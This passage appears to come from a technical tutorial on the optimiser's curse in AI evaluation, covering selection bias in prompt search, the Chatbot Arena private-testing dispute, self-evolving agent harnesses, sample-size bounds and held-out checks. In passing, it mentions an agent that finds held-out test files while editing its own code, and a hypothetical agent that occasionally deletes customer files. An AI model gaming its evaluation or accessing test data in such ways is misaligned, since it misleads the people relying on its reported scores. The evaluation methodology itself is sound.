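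### Stricter acceptance rules and a small audit

One remedy for a loop that accepts too many lucky rewrites is to demand more evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang tried three rules for this in the pre-registered runs. The first applied McNemar's significance test to the items where the old and new instructions got different results. The second, "select-then-confirm", picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The third, a Bayesian rule, shrank each measured gain according to how good rewrites had been in pilot runs, and accepted a rewrite only if the corrected gain was still positive.

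None of these rules beat keeping whatever scored higher. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower in held-out accuracy, averaged over 32 pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, which is within the noise. On TREC, the significance test ended 7.4 points lower for the 1.5B model and 12.3 lower for the 7B model, because 16 items are rarely enough to show that a good rewrite is better. On Banking77 it accepted no rewrites, which was about the best any rule could do there.

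The same rules had looked useful when Hu and Tang tested decisions one at a time on new items. Keeping whichever version scored higher on 16 items lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mostly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. The advantage disappeared in complete runs. Lock-in may explain part of this, since a loop that reuses its items already has a hidden threshold, and adding a second one mainly blocks real improvements.

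A separate check on the result worked better than a stricter rule inside the loop. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loop's estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The estimate from the 64-item check had no average bias and a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points. The check used 128 scored answers, a tenth of the number the loop had already used.

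An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average true gain in these runs was 6.2, so the audit would often fail to show whether a particular run had improved anything. When the selection set is already large, a small audit can also be less accurate than the loop's own report. With 256 selection items, the report was still 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit. A developer with that many selection items would need an audit set of more than 128 items to get a more accurate estimate than the loop's report.

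### Many private variants on a public leaderboard

Choosing among whole models raises the same problem, and the best-known dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model of paired contests (the Bradley–Terry model) turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models.

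Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. Their theoretical argument is the optimiser's curse, and they tested it by submitting their own models. Two copies of the same model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. It estimated the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and argued that the effect fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It also said any provider may test several variants.

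The objection holds even though the intervals overlap. Noise alone can produce a 17-point difference, so a provider that publishes the higher of two such scores will overstate its model's performance on average. The size of this overstatement depends on the number of votes. The intervals in Singh and colleagues' experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points per score. Each variant collects its own votes, so the errors should be close to independent, and the formula gives an average overstatement of about 6 points for the better of two identical models and 22 for the best of 27.

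With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the top scorer among 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. The operators' figure of 11 is close to this. The two sides' measurements are therefore compatible, and both roughly match the theory.

Singh and colleagues' simulation is harder to defend. They say in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants are spread, which the researchers chose, and that the simulation mixes lucky variants with variants that really are better. The second objection is sound, because if a company tests 27 variants and releases one that users truly prefer, that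 preference legitimately raises the variant's score.

Making several submissions may still be unfair to a rival that makes only one, because the rival can't benefit from picking the luckiest score or from searching for a better model. Simon Willison, a software developer who followed the dispute on his weblog, argued that the operators did not address the incentive to make several submissions in their first replies, and that the public could have learned something useful about the companies from the unpublished scores.

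Votes cast on a model after its release are, in effect, a held-out test. The leaderboard, now called Arena, marks a score as preliminary if it rests on votes from before the release, and removes the mark once enough new votes arrive (Arena, 2026). Providers may still test several variants before release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The operators share the private scores only with the company that submitted the variants, so Singh and colleagues could not measure the overstatement for an actual release such as Llama 4.

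### Agents and the programs around them

An agent's behaviour depends on its harness, the program that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory. Several recent systems let a model rewrite its own harness and keep the version that solves the most tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that developers have tested the final harness on the same tasks they used to find it.

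They tested one such system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the held-out experiment, the system rewrote the harness using 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 more, and ran it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% with both the original harness and the rewritten one. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

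The figures are too coarse to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the system overfits severely to the tasks it searches on. With two runs on each of 34 tasks, one extra success adds 1.5 points, so the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini amount to about one success each. When the search and the final test used the same tasks, the evolved harness raised the success rate of a single attempt by only 2.1 points on average, from 67.6% to 69.7%. A fall from 2.1 points to zero could easily be chance. The choice between versions also rested on just 10 tasks, which is hardly enough to identify a better harness even if the search had found one.

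The comparison with simpler methods is more informative. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts passes its tests, harness evolution solves 79.0% of tasks, while running the original harness five times solves 82.0%. Most of the apparent benefit of evolving the harness therefore comes from having several tries at each task. Users get that benefit only if the tests are available when the agent does real work.

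The results were different on games. Allowing the agent to revise its harness while it played raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison method had the same budget, and both methods were scored by their best result on each game, so luck in taking the best result is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the agent fitted each harness to one game, and these scores don't measure how well that harness would do on another.

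Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. They ran two such methods three times each on web-browsing benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the agent's results varied more from run to run with notes than without. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 7.8 points with one method and by 4.4 points without notes.

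A researcher who published the best of those three runs would overstate their average by at least 2.6 points. The same method's average improvement across the whole WebArena benchmark was 1.5 points, which Ye and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. When they shuffled the tasks, the improvement became a loss of 4.5 points. The usual order runs from easy tasks to hard ones, and the notes seem to depend on it. This loss followed a change in task order and involved no selection, so it is not an example of the optimiser's curse.

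Selecting problems that a model failed to solve can also make it appear to improve. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that train a model on its own answers, and tested an untrained copy of the model in the same way as a control. The copy made 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems and never solved 25 of them. In a second round of 128 attempts, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once. A researcher comparing a trained model with the first round would have mistaken such solutions for new abilities gained through training.

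The 25 problems were chosen because they had the lowest possible score, so some were included through bad luck, and their scores could rise but not fall. In 110 such comparisons of the untrained model with itself, an average of 17.6% of the problems counted as "newly solved". Two forms of self-training scored 17% to 36% on this measure, within the range the untrained model produced by chance. Training on a stronger model's answers scored 55% to 67%, which chance does not explain.

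### Where the theory gives a size and where only a direction

The theory has most accurately predicted how much selection inflates scores when the list of candidates was fixed in advance or the first choice was made on unused items. MIPROv2, the first round of the self-rewriting loops and the leaderboard's own simulation all meet one of these conditions. When a search writes new candidates based on earlier scores, the simple formula's estimate can be too high or too low. It was too high for each later replacement in the loops and too low for GEPA's final prompt. The data still support the prediction that selected candidates' scores are too high, and the error was large with 16 items and small with 256.

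All the close matches on prompts come from short tasks with one right answer and from models of at most 27 billion parameters. Hu and Tang did not test agents or programming tasks. They expect a larger curse when an agent's results vary between attempts, if the true differences between candidates stay the same. The studies of agents and stronger models used few or no held-out tasks, or did not select a winner. For a developer choosing among 20 versions of a coding agent, the predicted error of a point or two on 500 tasks is an extrapolation, because none of these studies chose a frontier agent from a long list and then ran it on several hundred new tasks.

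## Deciding how many test items to use and when to stop searching

A developer who has not yet collected the test items can decide how many to use. The main aim is a small optimality gap, meaning the chosen policy is nearly as good as the best candidate. A larger selection set also makes the winning score more accurate. Fresh items can correct that score later, but they cannot recover a better candidate already discarded.

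### How quickly a near-best candidate wins

Call a candidate near-optimal if its true value is within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's. The exponential convergence that Kleywegt and Shapiro prove for the single best candidate also holds for near-optimal ones: as the number of items grows, the probability that SAA chooses a candidate that is not near-optimal falls exponentially. Shapiro (2001), in *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, writes the result as an inequality for $K$ candidates and $n$ items:

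$$P(v_b - v_w > \epsilon) \;\le\; K e^{-\gamma n},$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that does not depend on $n$. In the earlier example of two checkpoints a point apart, the worse one's chance of winning falls from 22% on 500 items to 6% on 2,000 and 0.7% on 5,000.

The developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many items to collect, because $\gamma$ is unknown. It depends on the performance gap between the best candidate and the best one outside the near-optimal group, and on how much results vary from item to item. Kleywegt and Shapiro write that $\gamma$ "cannot be calculated (or even estimated) a priori", and regard the theorem as mainly of theoretical value.

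They also ran experiments on versions of a planning problem with 10 or 20 yes/no decisions, small enough to compute the true value of every solution. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 samples and recorded how often SAA found a good solution. Two versions, one with 10 decisions and one with 20, were designed to have many nearly optimal solutions. On these, the chance of finding the exact optimum rose slowly with sample size, but the chance of coming within 5% of it rose quickly. Choosing among adjacent checkpoints is likely to work the same way, so it makes more sense to accept any checkpoint within a set tolerance of the best than to look for the single best one.

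### A sample size that needs only the range of the scores

If each item's score lies between 0 and 1, a developer can calculate a sufficient number of items without knowing $\gamma$. Suppose every candidate's score is within $\epsilon/2$ of its true value. The best candidate then scores at least $v_b - \epsilon/2$, and the winner scores at least as high. The winner's true value is therefore at least $v_b - \epsilon$, so the optimality gap is at most $\epsilon$.

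Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded variables, limits the probability that one candidate's score is wrong by $\epsilon/2$ or more to $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of $K$ candidates is at most $K$ times as large. Setting that product to at most $\alpha$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}.$$

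With this many items, the gap is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the developer needs about 5,350 items to compare 20 candidates and about 9,000 to compare 2,000.

Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 555 test items to the number required. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan note that when a solution consists of yes/no decisions, each added decision doubles the number of solutions, but the required sample grows only in proportion to the number of decisions. A developer who builds prompts by including or omitting ten optional paragraphs has 1,024 candidates and needs about 8,500 items.

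A tighter tolerance requires far more items. The developer would need about 134,000 items to come within one point of the best of 20 candidates. With the 500 items of the running example, the formula guarantees only that the winner is within 16 points of the best.

### Why the bounds are larger than necessary

Kleywegt and Shapiro published their paper in 2002 with a third author, Tito Homem-de-Mello, and the three of them also derived a bound that uses variance. When $\epsilon$ is small and the developer always keeps the top scorer, it is

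$$n \;\ge\; \frac{3\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

For each candidate outside the near-optimal group, the difference between its result and the best candidate's varies from item to item. The largest variance of this difference among those candidates is $\sigma^2$. For pass/fail items, the variance cannot exceed the share of items on which the two candidates disagree. If that share is 8.4%, as in the example with a correlation of 0.8, about 600 items are enough for a five-point tolerance.

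The table compares the two bounds for 20 candidates at 95% confidence. The last column gives an estimate based on the normal distribution for a hard case, where one checkpoint is best and the other 19 are each worse by exactly the tolerance.

| Tolerated gap (points) | Range-based bound | Variance-based bound | Normal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,350 | 600 | 230 |
| 2 | 33,400 | 3,800 | 1,450 |
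| 1 | 134,000 | 15,100 | 5,800 |

The bounds differ mostly because the candidates are tested on the same items. The range-based bound has to hold even if one candidate tends to pass exactly the items that another fails, while the variance-based bound uses the high correlation between the checkpoints.

Even the variance-based bound is more than twice the normal estimate. It adds up the candidates' separate chances of overtaking the best one, so it counts more than once the cases where an unlucky draw for the best candidate lets several rivals overtake it. It also replaces each chance with a simpler expression that overestimates it. Shapiro calls such bounds too conservative for practical use, as do Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan, who add that $\sigma^2$ can be hard to estimate.

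For AI testing, estimating $\sigma^2$ is fairly easy. A developer can run the 20 checkpoints on a pilot set of 100 items, count the disagreements and put a cautious estimate into the formula. The result is only a planning estimate, because the pilot is a small sample.

Testing in stages also reduces the number of runs needed. Kleywegt and Shapiro used a published procedure that first discards the solutions that look clearly worse, then draws more observations to choose among the rest. It guarantees, at a preset confidence level, that the final choice is within a preset tolerance of the best solution tested. Running all 20 checkpoints on 5,350 items takes 107,000 runs. If the developer could drop 15 of them after 500 items each, the total would be about 34,000.

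### When a search writes its own candidates

Because of the logarithm, the number of test items needed grows slowly with the length of the list. But $K$ must count every candidate that could have entered the comparison, not only those the developer scored, because the proof adds up error probabilities over a list fixed before anyone sees a score. If a search uses scores to decide which candidates to write next, a different set of test items would have led it to different candidates, and $K$ must count those too.

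Suppose a program searches freely over prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, so there are 50,000 to the power of 100 possible prompts. For a five-point tolerance, the range-based bound is about 870,000 test items, even if the program scored only 80 prompts.

A search that uses little information from the selection set has a smaller effective list. In Hu and Tang's self-rewriting loops, the selection set affected later rewrites only by determining which of five instructions survived each round. If the model's random choices are held fixed, a 20-round loop could score at most $5^{20}$ instructions, or about 95 trillion. The bound is then about 28,700 items. Counting only the 81 instructions that a loop actually scored would give 6,470 items, which is too few for the guarantee.

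For numerical settings, the number of settings takes the place of $\ln K$. Shapiro covers the range of possible values with a fine grid and treats the grid points as the candidates. This works if a small change in a setting can change the true value only slightly. Let $D$ be the width of the range, $L$ the fastest rate at which the true value can change, and $d$ the number of settings. The bound, as Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan give it, is

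$$n \;\ge\; \frac{12\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(d\,\ln\frac{2DL}{\epsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

In this example, settings run from 0 to 1, and moving one by 0.01 changes the true value by at most one point. With the same disagreement rate and tolerance as before, the bound requires about 4,200 items for two settings and about 1.5 million for a thousand. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, so the bound is useless if the developer trains the weights on the selection set.

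Training on the selection set is still a form of SAA. *New sample complexity bounds for SAA under heavy-tailed-ness* points out that the optimality gap then corresponds to excess risk, a standard measure of how well a trained model generalises. In learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension often replaces the count of candidates. It is the size of the largest set of items on which the candidates could produce every possible pattern of passes and failures.

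In *General Feasibility Bounds for Sample Average Approximation via Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Lam and Li use VC dimension to study a related question, whether an SAA solution satisfies the constraints of the true problem. They show that when the VC dimension is finite, violations become exponentially rarer as the sample grows, at a rate that can be computed. But a large network can fit almost any pattern of answers to a few thousand items, so its VC dimension is too high to give a useful sample size.

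None of this affects 20 checkpoints trained on other data. All 20 are fixed before the developer scores any of them, so $K$ is 20 regardless of how many weights each one has.

### Rare failures that cost a great deal

Even a short, fixed list of policies can require a very large test set. The earlier example of three policies with one rare, decisive item is a case of a construction by Kleywegt and Shapiro. The rare item occurs with probability $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ can be any positive number and was about 1,000 in that example. On the rare item, the "risky" policy loses $2k$ and the "lottery" policy gains $k$. The policy that always scores zero is the best of the three.

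The zero policy scores lower than the risky policy on any test set without a rare item. On a test set with a rare item, it cannot get the top score unless $n$ exceeds $k/2$, because the lottery policy loses only 2 on each ordinary item. Since $k$ has no upper limit, no sample size is large enough for every problem, even with only three candidates.

Passing $k/2$ is not enough to make the right choice likely. With $k$ equal to 1,000, the zero policy wins about 37% of the time on 1,000 items and about 95% of the time on 8,000. The variance-based bound for 95% confidence is about 49,000 items. The range-based bound grows with the square of the range of possible scores and is about 38 million items.

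The risky policy resembles an agent that does slightly better than its rivals on ordinary tasks but deletes a customer's files once in 1,000 tasks. The probability that 500 tasks include no deletion is $0.999^{500}$, or 61%, and in that case the agent looks better than a safe one.

A test with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%, approximately $3/n$. Zero failures in 500 items therefore shows only that the rate is below about 0.6%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 items without a failure.

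A policy that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass that 3,000-item test only 74% of the time. A test with about 4,740 items that allows one failure gives the same assurance, and this policy would pass it 92% of the time.

The 0.6% limit applies to a policy chosen before the test. If the developer tests 20 candidates on 500 items and picks one because it had no failures, the limit has to allow for 20 chances of a lucky result. Dividing the 5% error probability by 20 raises the limit to about 1.2%.

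Testing where failures are likely reduces the number of items needed. Suppose the developer knows that the agent can delete files only during storage clean-up requests, which make up 2% of its work. An overall deletion rate of one in 1,000 is then one in 20 among those requests, so a test of 500 of them would almost certainly include a deletion. If the test produced no deletions, the upper limit on the overall rate would be 0.6% of 2%, or about one in 8,400. This is a simple case of importance sampling, in which informative cases are drawn more often and the results are weighted to reflect their true frequency. The result depends on the assumptions that clean-up requests make up 2% of the work and that no other request can trigger the failure.

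### Estimating the optimality gap after the choice

Planning bounds have to cover every problem of a given kind, while a developer who has already chosen a policy can estimate the gap for the actual candidates. Mak and colleagues introduced the usual method, the multiple-replications procedure. The developer fixes the chosen policy and draws $m$ fresh batches of $n$ items. All the candidates run on every batch. In each batch, the developer finds the top score and subtracts the chosen policy's score on the same items. If $\bar G$ is the average of these differences and $s_G$ their standard deviation, the upper confidence limit on the optimality gap is

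$$\bar G + t_{m-1,\alpha}\,\frac{s_G}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $t_{m-1,\alpha}$ is the usual one-sided multiplier from Student's t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

Suppose the developer in the running example chose checkpoint 3 and tests it with five batches of 500 items.

| Batch | Top checkpoint | Its score (%) | Checkpoint 3 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 73.0 | 70.8 | 2.2 |
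| 2 | 7 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 2.4 |

The differences average 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The multiplier for five batches at 95% confidence is 2.13, so the margin is 0.8 points and the upper limit is 2.8. This example uses five batches to keep the arithmetic short. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2009) usually uses 20 to 30, because the margin relies on the average difference being close to normally distributed.

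Using the same items for both scores makes the estimate more precise. The score difference between two of these checkpoints has a standard error of 1.3 points on a shared set of 500 items, compared with 2.9 points on separate sets. Using the same items also rules out negative estimates, since the top score in a batch cannot be lower than the chosen policy's score.

The estimate is too high on average, because the top score in each batch has the usual upward bias. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good, with a correlation of 0.8, the differences would still average 1.7 points. An estimate of 2.0 is therefore weak evidence that the list contains a better checkpoint, though the upper limit of 2.8 is still valid.

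### Many small batches or one large one

A developer with a fixed supply of fresh items has to choose between larger batches, which reduce the bias, and more batches, which make the margin more reliable. Lam and Qian (2018) describe this trade-off in *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging*.

In *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, Bayraksan and Morton (2005) avoid part of this trade-off with a single-replication procedure, which uses all the items as one batch. The developer finds the top candidate and compares it with the chosen policy item by item. If the item-level differences have standard deviation $s$, the estimated gap between the two policies has a margin of $1.645\,s/\sqrt{n}$ at 95% confidence. They prove that this margin is valid even though the top candidate depends on the same items and the estimated gap need not be normally distributed.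 The proof works because the top candidate scores at least as high on these items as the truly best one. The estimated gap is therefore at least as large as the difference between two fixed policies, to which the usual normal theory applies.

The table shows the average results of dividing 2,500 fresh items in different ways when all 20 checkpoints are equally good, so the true gap is zero.

| Division of the items | Average estimate (points) | Margin | Upper limit |
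|---|---|---|---|
| 25 batches of 100 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 batches of 500 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 batches of 1,250, item-level margin | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 batch of 2,500, item-level margin | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The single batch gives the lowest limit, but that limit can be badly wrong when the chosen policy happens to score highest on that batch, because the estimated gap and the margin are then both zero. In Bayraksan and Morton's example with 50 observations, this happens 24% of the time for the worst possible solution, so an interval meant to contain the true gap 90% of the time does so at most 76% of the time.

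The same can happen with checkpoints. If the developer chose the worse of the two that are a point apart, it would still score highest on a batch of 500 items 22% of the time, and the estimated gap would then be exactly zero. With two independent batches, both estimates would be zero only about 5% of the time. Bayraksan and Morton recommend averaging the results of two batches when a full set of replications requires too much computation.

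Lam and Qian identify another weakness of the single batch. The margin depends on which candidate comes top, and nearly equal candidates can differ greatly in how often they disagree with the chosen policy. On 500 items, the margin is 2.1 points if the top candidate disagrees with the chosen policy on 8.4% of them, and 4.8 points if it disagrees on 42%.

Their alternative is bagging: drawing many random subsets from the same items, finding the best average score in each, and averaging those best scores. A separate formula estimates the standard error from how much each item affects the best scores. They warn that bagging takes more computation because it requires solving the optimisation again for every subset. For a fixed list of policies, this takes very little computation, because the developer has already recorded every pass and failure and only has to recalculate averages.

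### Search more, add items or stop

The upper limit can be high because the chosen policy is poor, the estimate is biased or the margin is wide. Kleywegt and Shapiro separate the limit into these parts, plus a random error that averages zero, because each calls for a different response. More batches narrow the margin and larger batches reduce the bias, but neither improves the chosen policy.

The developer can distinguish bias from a real gap by repeating the calculation on half-sized batches, since bias grows when batches shrink and a real gap does not. If the bias is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, the corrected estimate is

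$$\frac{\bar G_n - \bar G_{n/2}/\sqrt{2}}{1 - 1/\sqrt{2}}.$$

In the example, batches of 500 gave an estimated gap of 2.0 points. If half-batches of 250 gave 2.8, the corrected gap would be close to zero and the developer would have no reason to replace checkpoint 3. If they gave 2.4, the corrected gap would be about 1.0 point. The correction magnifies random error, and the rate at which the bias shrinks as batches grow is usually unknown. Bayraksan and Morton's tutorial describes a version that also uses quarter-sized batches to estimate that rate.

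If a real gap remains, the developer can choose again using all the items collected so far. If the upper limit is already small, comparing the same 20 checkpoints further can gain very little, so the developer should stop, or look for new candidates if the chosen policy is not good enough. The procedure compares the chosen policy only with the others on the list, so it can't show what a wider search might find.

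Kleywegt and Shapiro suggest a rough rule for judging whether to continue a search, based on how many attempts in a row have failed to beat the current best. If every probability of success was equally plausible before these attempts, then after 50 failures there is a 95% chance that the next attempt's probability of success is at most 5.7%. After 20 failures, the limit is about 13%.

The rule assumes that each attempt has the same probability of success, so it suits independent prompts from one generator better than a search that learns as it goes. It also requires accurate comparisons, so Kleywegt and Shapiro use a larger, separate sample to make them. On a small selection set, a long run of failures may only mean that the current best had a lucky score. The rule also doesn't estimate how large the next improvement would be.

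A developer who checks the gap repeatedly during a search and stops the first time the limit looks small may be stopping on a lucky batch. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan describe a rule that uses fresh items for each check and increases their number as the checks continue. Another rule adds an allowance, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$, to the single-batch limit. With 20 equally good checkpoints and a five-point tolerance, the developer would typically stop at about 1,400 items with this allowance and at about 300 without it.

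For a fixed list, most of the work is running the candidates. The five-batch example takes 2,500 items and 50,000 runs, and 30 batches of the same size would take 15,000 items and 300,000 runs. Scoring only the chosen policy on the 2,500 items takes 2,500 runs but does not estimate the optimality gap.

The developer needs much more computation to estimate how far a policy is from the best that training or prompt search could have produced. Each batch needs its own search or training run, so 30 batches require 30 runs, while the single-replication procedure requires one. Even the extra runs may not give a valid limit on the gap, because the procedure requires the highest score that any permitted policy could achieve on each batch, and training and prompt search usually find only a good score. The estimated gap may then be too small, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

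## Dividing the test items and running the held-out check

Checking how well the chosen policy performs takes much less work than estimating its optimality gap, because only that policy has to run on fresh items. Kleywegt and Shapiro therefore choose a solution using a modest sample of size $N$, then evaluate it on an independent, larger sample of size $N'$. In their problems, the work of finding the best solution grows at least in proportion to $N$, and often exponentially, whereas evaluating one solution only requires averaging $N'$ results. The same results give an estimated variance of $S^2/N'$ for that average, where $S^2$ is the variance of the individual results.

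In AI testing too, a selection item takes more runs than a held-out item, which takes only one. Each selection item takes 20 runs if there are 20 checkpoints, or 81 in a self-rewriting loop that scores 81 instructions.

The developer has to divide the items into a selection set and a held-out set before the search begins. During the search, the developer can use the selection set in any way, including showing the model its failures and rewriting prompts in response to scores. After the search, the developer freezes the policy by fixing the model version, prompt, tools, sampling settings and time limits. The developer then runs the frozen policy once on the held-out set and reports that score with its confidence interval, whatever the result. Hu and Tang's 64-item audit was a small check of this kind.

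### Why the held-out score is unbiased

Let $A$ stand for everything that influenced the choice: the selection items, all the scores on them, the random numbers in the search program and the developer's own hunches. Given $A$, the chosen policy $w$ is fixed, while the held-out items are still independent draws from the same distribution. If $\tilde v_w$ is the policy's average score on those items, then

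$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde v_w \mid A] = v_w.$$

The winner's luck on the selection items does not carry over to the held-out items. This argument does not require normally distributed scores, equal noise or a known number of candidates. It also holds when a search generates new candidates in response to earlier scores, where the formula based on $K$ fails.

An ordinary confidence interval around the winning score is no substitute for the held-out check. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated a choice among 50 equally good candidates scored on the same 500 items. The winning score was 4.3 points too high on average. Its nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time and otherwise lay entirely above it.

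The held-out check corrects the reported score but doesn't change which policy is chosen. Kleywegt and Shapiro also use the larger sample to improve the choice, by repeating the optimisation on several small samples and comparing the resulting solutions on the large one. But the large sample is then used for selection, so the top score on it is biased again. If a developer scores five equally good checkpoints on 1,000 held-out items and reports the best score, that score will be about 0.75 points too high on average, assuming the same correlation of 0.8 as before. An unbiased score would require a third set of items.

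### Splitting 1,500 items

A developer with a fixed number of test items has to take each held-out item from the selection set, which makes the choice of policy less reliable.

Suppose the developer has 1,500 items and 20 checkpoints with pass rates near 70% and a correlation of 0.8. Let the checkpoints' true values be normally distributed with a standard deviation $u$ of 1.2 points. This is about what remained of the 1.5-point spread of scores in the earlier example after subtracting the noise. If $s_N$ is the standard deviation of the noise specific to each score on $N$ selection items, the average optimality gap is

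$$m_K\,u\left(1-\frac{u}{\sqrt{u^2+s_N^2}}\right).$$

The margins in the table are for 95% intervals, and all figures are in percentage points. The last column assumes that the winner and the checkpoint it would replace get different results on 8.4% of items.

| Selection items | Held-out items | Average optimality gap | Margin on the winner's score | Margin on its gain over the old checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
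| 250 | 1,250 | 0.72 | ±2.5 | ±1.6 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.46 | ±2.8 | ±1.8 |
| 750 | 750 | 0.34 | ±3.3 | ±2.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.27 | ±4.0 | ±2.5 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 0.22 | ±5.7 | ±3.6 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.19 | none | none |

A split of 500 items for selection and 1,000 for the held-out check looks sensible here. Moving 500 items from the held-out set to the selection set would improve the deployed checkpoint by only 0.2 points on average, but would widen the margin of error on its score from 2.8 points to 4.0 and double the selection runs from 10,000 to 20,000. Moving 250 items from the selection set to the held-out set would lower the deployed checkpoint's true performance by about a quarter of a point and narrow the margin by only 0.3 points.

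If the winning checkpoint scored 73% on the 500 selection items and then passes 700 of the 1,000 held-out items, the developer reports 70%, with a 95% interval from 67.2% to 72.8%. They don't report the 73% as a measure of performance because they used it to choose the checkpoint.

The best split depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to pick the best of the 20 checkpoints, but does not need to know how good it is, could put all the items into the selection set. A developer who has to show that a policy meets a strict standard needs a larger held-out set.

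### Keeping related items together

A random split can be misleading when items come in related groups, such as bugs from one code repository, questions about one document or variations on one template. Suppose the 1,500 items are five questions on each of 300 documents, and the differences between two checkpoints' results have a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same document, as in the earlier example. If the developer assigns questions to the two sets at random, most documents will have questions in both. A checkpoint that wins partly because it suits those documents will keep that advantage on the held-out questions.

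With 20 equally good checkpoints, the winning score would be about 2.2 points too high on average, and the held-out score would still be about 0.9 points too high. Assigning whole documents, 100 to the selection set and 200 to the held-out set, removes the error in the held-out score. But it makes the choice of checkpoint noisier, because the selection set covers 100 documents instead of about 260, and the winning score is then 3.0 points too high.

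The confidence interval also has to allow for the families, so its standard error is again based on document totals. If a single checkpoint's results have a correlation of 0.5 within a document, the margin of error on 1,000 held-out items is 4.9 points, compared with 2.8 if the results were independent.

Which test items must stay on the same side of the split depends on where the policy will be used. If a coding agent will work on the same repositories that supplied the test items, the developer can split the items within each repository, because performing well on those repositories is part of the agent's true value. If customers will bring their own repositories, the developer has to hold out whole repositories.

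### The old policy, repeated runs and leaks

The old checkpoint should run on the same held-out items as the winner. Suppose it passes 680 of the 1,000. The two checkpoints get different results on 84 items, of which the winner passes 52 and the old checkpoint 32. The winner's gain is 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points. If the old checkpoint had run on a different 1,000 items, the margin of error would be about 4 points and the developer could not tell whether the winner was better.

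When a policy's output varies from run to run, the developer can run each item several times and average its results. The average still counts as one observation, because the runs share the item's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues ran five prompts ten times each on 1,001 law questions, and only 11.6% of the question-prompt pairs switched between right and wrong. Counting the ten runs as separate questions would make the standard error about three times too small. Their method keeps all the runs of an item together, and its 95% intervals contained the target value in 95.05% of trials, whether each item had one run or two.

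The check also fails if details of the held-out items reach the search. Those items become development material if an engineer reads the held-out failures and adds a sentence to the prompt, or if an agent finds the test files on the machine where it edits its own code. The developer can reduce this risk by storing the items and outputs where neither the engineers nor the search program can open them, and by releasing only the total score. Even the total reveals some information if people look at it repeatedly while they are still making changes.

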